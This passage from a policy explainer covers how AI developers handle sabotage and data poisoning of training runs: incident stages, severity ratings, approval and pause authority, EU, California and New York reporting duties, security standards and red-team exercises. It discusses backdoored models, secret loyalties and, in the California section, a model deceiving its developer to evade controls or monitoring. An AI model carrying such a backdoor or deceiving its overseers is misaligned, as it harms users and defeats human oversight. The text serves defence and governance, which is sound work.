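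Knowing the trigger helps even more, because the company can search its saved prompts and files for it and review the matches first. The search should also cover variations of the trigger, and the company should not use the suspect model or related models for the review. A company that keeps prompts for only 90 days could search less than half of the 200 days.

Code is the most obvious thing to recheck because it keeps running after the model is withdrawn. Users should also review decisions still in force, such as a rejected loan or a chosen supplier, and reports that other people still rely on. Anyone who fine-tuned the model or trained another model on its answers has a derived model and needs to go through the same recovery as the developer. Most casual conversations need no review.

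All of this depends on users knowing which model produced each piece of work. A company can find the affected items with a simple search if it recorded the model's name and version with each one. If it recorded only "written with AI", it will have to treat work from every model it used in those 200 days as suspect.

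## Severity levels, reporting duties and the authority to stop a run

Recovery goes better when an organisation has agreed in advance who can declare an incident, how to judge the damage and who may stop a training run. No published scheme appears to cover all three for sabotage and poisoning, so the stages and severity ratings below are examples that a company could adapt.

### Declaring an incident before anyone can prove intent

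Of the four conditions that define sabotage and poisoning, intent is usually the hardest to establish, and a company that waits for proof of it may lose the evidence it needs. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide from the law firm group act legal, reports that the European Commission wants companies to track relevant information before anything goes wrong, because early signs of an incident easily disappear. The Commission also says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal is unsure whether this will hold in practice. An internal declaration can likewise describe an event without accusing anyone.

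| Stage | Evidence | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected | A specific anomaly that routine checks for faults have not explained | Suspends deletion of logs and checkpoints, and opens an investigation |
| Probable | Someone made a change that nobody with authority approved, and an accident looks less likely than a deliberate act | Holds back releases, traces derived models and checks its legal duties |
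| Confirmed | All four conditions, including evidence of intent such as access records, messages or an admission | Takes disciplinary or legal action |

In the earlier example of how signs of intent add up, a company that declared nothing until sabotage was more likely than not would have to wait for a third independent sign. The first sign raised the chance to only about 2 per cent. That is enough to justify keeping old logs, which costs little, but far too low to justify accusing a colleague.

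The ByteDance intern case could have gone through all three stages. If the former colleagues' account is right, the video team had reason to suspect sabotage once routine checks had failed to explain the crashes, and finding altered code would have made sabotage probable. Outsiders could not treat it as confirmed until 2026, when Tian admitted interfering. Declaring an incident early might have preserved weeks of evidence and kept him out of the meetings about the failures.

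The company should record whether the model is corrupt separately from how likely sabotage is. Investigators may prove that an unapproved dataset damaged a model but never learn who added it or why. The event then stays at "probable", but the model still needs repair. If they find an innocent explanation, they should close the investigation and keep the file in case the same anomaly returns.

### Rating the severity

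Severity describes how much harm an incident could cause, regardless of its stage, which describes how sure investigators are. A suspected backdoor in a coding agent that customers are using deserves a faster response than a confirmed attempt to slow down an experiment.

| Factor | Lower severity | Higher severity |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | An experiment, or a run still in progress | A released model, or one that has helped to train others |
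| Kind of effect | Slower training or a general loss of quality | A backdoor, a secret loyalty or an effect nobody has identified |
| Dwell time | Shorter than the company keeps its logs | Longer than the company keeps its logs |
| Last trusted point | A recent checkpoint with complete records | No trusted checkpoint after the start of the run |

The company should use reach and effect to decide how quickly to act. It should use dwell time and the last trusted point to decide how widely to search and how much to plan to rebuild. In the worked example of recovery, both companies needed to act at once, but Company B also needed a much wider search because it had no logs of the run.

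Averaging the four ratings would be a mistake. An average would rate a backdoor planted last week in a released model with excellent records as moderate, even though customers are already at risk. An unidentified effect belongs in the higher column because it may be a backdoor.

### Who can approve a change

Banerjee and Aarne recommend that several people authorise each release and that someone independent checks that the released weights match the approved checkpoint. The log should record who approved the release, what tests were run and how the developer intended the model to behave. Investigators could later compare that intention with what the model does.

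A second approver helps most if the saboteur cannot choose who it is. If one employee in 1,000 would knowingly approve a sabotaged change and software picks the reviewer at random, a saboteur has a one in 1,000 chance of getting an accomplice. An honest reviewer can still miss a well-disguised change, especially when there are many changes to read, so a company might reserve the closest reviews for those that affect what a model learns.

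Separation of duties extends the same idea to managers. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI, has a safety chapter for the most capable models. It suggests that executives such as the head of research manage the risks from their own work, while another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors them. The second executive must not also run research or product development. A board committee oversees both, and internal auditors check the arrangement.

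The code's possible insider threats include disgruntled employees, senior managers and AI models. It calls for background checks on anyone who might get access to unreleased weights, training in how to recognise and report insider threats, and periodic tests of staff integrity. OWASP also recommends screening development staff. But executives may be able to override these controls, so any override should automatically go to the board committee.

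All this slows people down, and the damage to trust could be as serious as the lost time. A monitoring programme that wrongly flags 1 per cent of 2,000 employees puts 20 innocent people under suspicion, perhaps without finding a saboteur. People who feel watched may also be less willing to admit mistakes, which cause far more failed runs than sabotage does. The code's signs of a healthy culture include staff saying in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, and no retaliation against people who report risks to the authorities.

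### Who can stop the run

Stopping a large run is expensive. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, a cluster of 16,000 chips costs about $770,000 a day. In computing time alone, it is cheaper to keep training during an investigation. A pause wastes those days for certain, whereas continuing wastes them only if the run turns out to be corrupt. Pausing makes sense when a corrupt run would do enough further harm in the meantime:

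**p × (t + S) > t**

Here *p* is the chance that the run is corrupt, *t* is the length of the investigation in days, and *S* is the further harm in days of cluster time. If the chance is 10 per cent and the investigation takes three days, the further harm has to exceed 27 days of cluster time to justify stopping the run.

Harm on that scale is possible if an intruder is still active, if other models are learning from the suspect one, or if a model in reinforcement learning can act on real systems. The company can often prevent the harm more cheaply by cutting the suspect model off from other models and outside systems while training continues. A pause costs less if the cluster can do other useful work, such as replaying suspicious intervals.

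The person who decides whether to stop a run should not be under pressure to finish the model. The European Commission's code is weak on this point. Its signatories promise to continue development only if they judge the risks acceptable, but the code makes the executives who own the risk responsible for managing serious incidents. Those executives may be the heads of research or product, who have the most to lose from a delay. A company that follows the code should also give its chief risk officer the power to stop a run.

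One workable arrangement would let any engineer on duty pause a run for up to four hours. A full four-hour pause would cost about $130,000 on the cluster above. The chief risk officer or head of security would have to approve a longer pause, and two people, one of them from outside the team, would have to approve the restart. An insider could pause runs just to cause delay, but the time limit would contain the damage and the log would show who did it repeatedly. Engineers will not use this authority unless they know they won't be punished for an honest false alarm.

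### When the law requires a report

Suppose a developer discovers that someone has poisoned the training run of a leading model, and nobody has been hurt. The developer would probably have to tell the EU's regulator if an intruder had reached the weights. In California and New York, it usually would not have to tell anyone.

#### The European Union

Article 15, the best-known provision on poisoning in the EU's AI Act, requires high-risk AI systems to have measures against data poisoning where appropriate. These systems include AI used in hiring and medical devices. Article 15 sets no deadline for reporting an attack, and it does not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July, and the *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, notes that the duties for one group of high-risk systems now start on 2 August 2028.

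*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that a separate part of the Act covers leading general-purpose models. *Article 55* requires their developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. *Recital 115* confirms that developing a model, as well as using it, can cause a serious incident.

The code of practice gives more precise deadlines. Developers must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning, or reasonably suspecting, that their model was involved. Such breaches include "exfiltration" of weights, which the code defines to include unauthorised access even if nothing is copied. Developers would therefore probably have to report an intruder who reached the stored checkpoints. It is less clear whether they would have to report an intruder who reached only the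 training data, which might not count as one of the model's "associated assets", or a saboteur who was an employee with legitimate access.

Someone who poisons a public web page has not broken into the developer's systems, so there may be no breach to report. The AI Office could still find out, more slowly, through the report that developers give it before releasing a model. This report explains why the model's risks are acceptable, and developers must update it if that explanation no longer holds. The code lists near misses, in which a serious incident could have happened but did not, among the possible reasons for an update. The developer has a "reasonable" time to complete the update, then five business days to share it. If the developer abandons a poisoned run before release, there may be no report to update.

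The code also requires signatories to keep records of serious incidents for at least five years. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that signing is voluntary. But Article 55 itself is binding. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

#### California and New York

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". Unauthorised changes to a model's weights count only if they result in death or bodily injury. Poisoned data may not count as an unauthorised change, because the developer's own approved software changes the weights.

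The developer must report two main kinds of incident even when nobody is injured. The first is harm from a catastrophic risk, which can include more than $1 billion of property damage in a single incident. The second is a model deceiving the developer to get around its controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. A model with a secret loyalty might do this, but one with a simple, untriggered backdoor would not.

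The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), introduced in January to amend the state's RAISE Act, uses the same definition. Under the bill, developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe that it has occurred, so they cannot wait for confirmation. The governor signed the final version on 27 March, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) confirms that the signed law covers deceptive models.

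| Law | Must the developer report a poisoned run if nobody is hurt? | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the code of practice | Probably, if an intruder reached the weights; otherwise perhaps only by updating the model's risk report | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Five days for a serious breach |
| California SB 53 | Usually not | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery |
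| New York RAISE Act | Usually not | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from a reasonable belief |

If a reportable incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Both state laws apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Even a very large model can fall below that threshold. Pretraining the K2 flagship took at most about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token.

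The state laws do more to prevent tampering than to expose it. Companies that develop covered models and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes, including those made by insiders. Both states also prohibit materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A company could therefore legally say nothing about a poisoned run, but it could not knowingly give the public false assurances about a catastrophic risk the poisoning had created.

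The injury condition makes sense as a way to avoid flooding officials with minor cases, but it fits backdoors poorly because the best time to warn other developers is before anyone uses the trigger. A better rule might require developers to report confidentially any probable backdoor they find in a released model.

### Security levels for theft and for tampering

Companies have much better guidance on preventing theft than on preventing tampering. RAND's framework for protecting model weights grades defences by the attackers they should withstand. In Banerjee and Aarne's summary of the upper levels, level 3 covers attackers with about ten experienced professionals and up to $1 million. Level 4 covers operations by about 100 people over a year with up to $10 million, and level 5 covers top-priority state operations with 1,000 people, several years and almost $1 billion.

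The EU code has the same imbalance. It sets six objectives for keeping unreleased weights from being copied or accessed, but its only specific measure against training sabotage is to check the data "for indications of tampering". It sets no standard for how thorough the check should be.

Newer work has not filled the gap. The SL5 Task Force is developing standards for level 5, but these too are for protecting weights. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) names data poisoning as a risk that sets AI apart from other software, and it contributed to an ETSI standard. That standard sets the same baseline for everyone, without higher levels of protection against stronger attackers.

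Banerjee and Aarne propose that NIST add integrity protections to levels 3, 4 and 5, in the same voluntary standard as protections against theft. A shared standard makes sense because limits on who can reach the weights help against both theft and sabotage. But some defences help only against theft. For example, restricting how fast data can leave a cluster does not stop someone from adding a poisoned file.

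Grading attackers by their resources also works less well for poisoning than for weight theft. Stealing weights from a well-defended company takes a skilled team, but one person with a website can try to poison a public crawl. An integrity standard would so need to grade defences by the attacker's route as well as the attacker's resources. For example, a company might reach level 4 against intruders while its defences against poisoned web data met no level.

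### Sharing warnings and testing defences

A single poisoned website can affect every developer that crawls it, so one company's discovery could help the others. Banerjee and Aarne want the US Department of Homeland Security to set up a centre where AI developers and cloud companies would share reports of incidents and new attack methods, and security agencies would share what they know about attackers and software flaws. The White House has proposed a similar centre for critical industries that use AI rather than for the companies that build it.

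Antitrust law is one obstacle to sharing information. Banerjee and Aarne note that existing legal protections for sharing cybersecurity information may not cover data poisoning. They want the department to create an explicit exemption, which would probably need an act of Congress. Leading developers already have an information-sharing agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but it lacks these protections and the government doesn't take part.

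Companies may still withhold information, because a report could embarrass them or reveal how they filter their data. Agencies may do the same, as the NSA did with fast16. A leak from the centre could teach attackers which methods work. Members could reduce that risk by sharing only the addresses and hashes of poisoned files, which are enough for others to check their own data.

Banerjee and Aarne also propose government-led exercises modelled on Eligible Receiver, a 1997 exercise in which an NSA team simulated attacks on US military networks and critical infrastructure using only publicly available tools. It exposed weak defences, and the findings helped lead to the creation of what is now US Cyber Command. In the AI version, intelligence agencies would try to break into developers' systems, while private specialists with various levels of access would try to corrupt models. One or two companies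 would volunteer at first, and by the third year the exercises could become compulsory for developers with large federal contracts.

The specialists would attack a copy of the training system to avoid ruining a real training run. Banerjee and Aarne are not confident that this would be realistic enough. They are also unsure how to test poisoning during pretraining, because later training may remove the planted behaviour, and the specialists would have to complete both stages to find out.

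Some companies, particularly those with customers abroad, may be reluctant to let an intelligence agency probe the systems that hold their most valuable models. The results would be classified, which would keep them from attackers but also prevent outside researchers from checking them. Sharing anonymised lessons with the participating companies, as Banerjee and Aarne suggest, would help only those companies. Publishing how many planted changes the defenders found, and how long it took to find them, would show everyone else how well detection worked without explaining how any attack was done.
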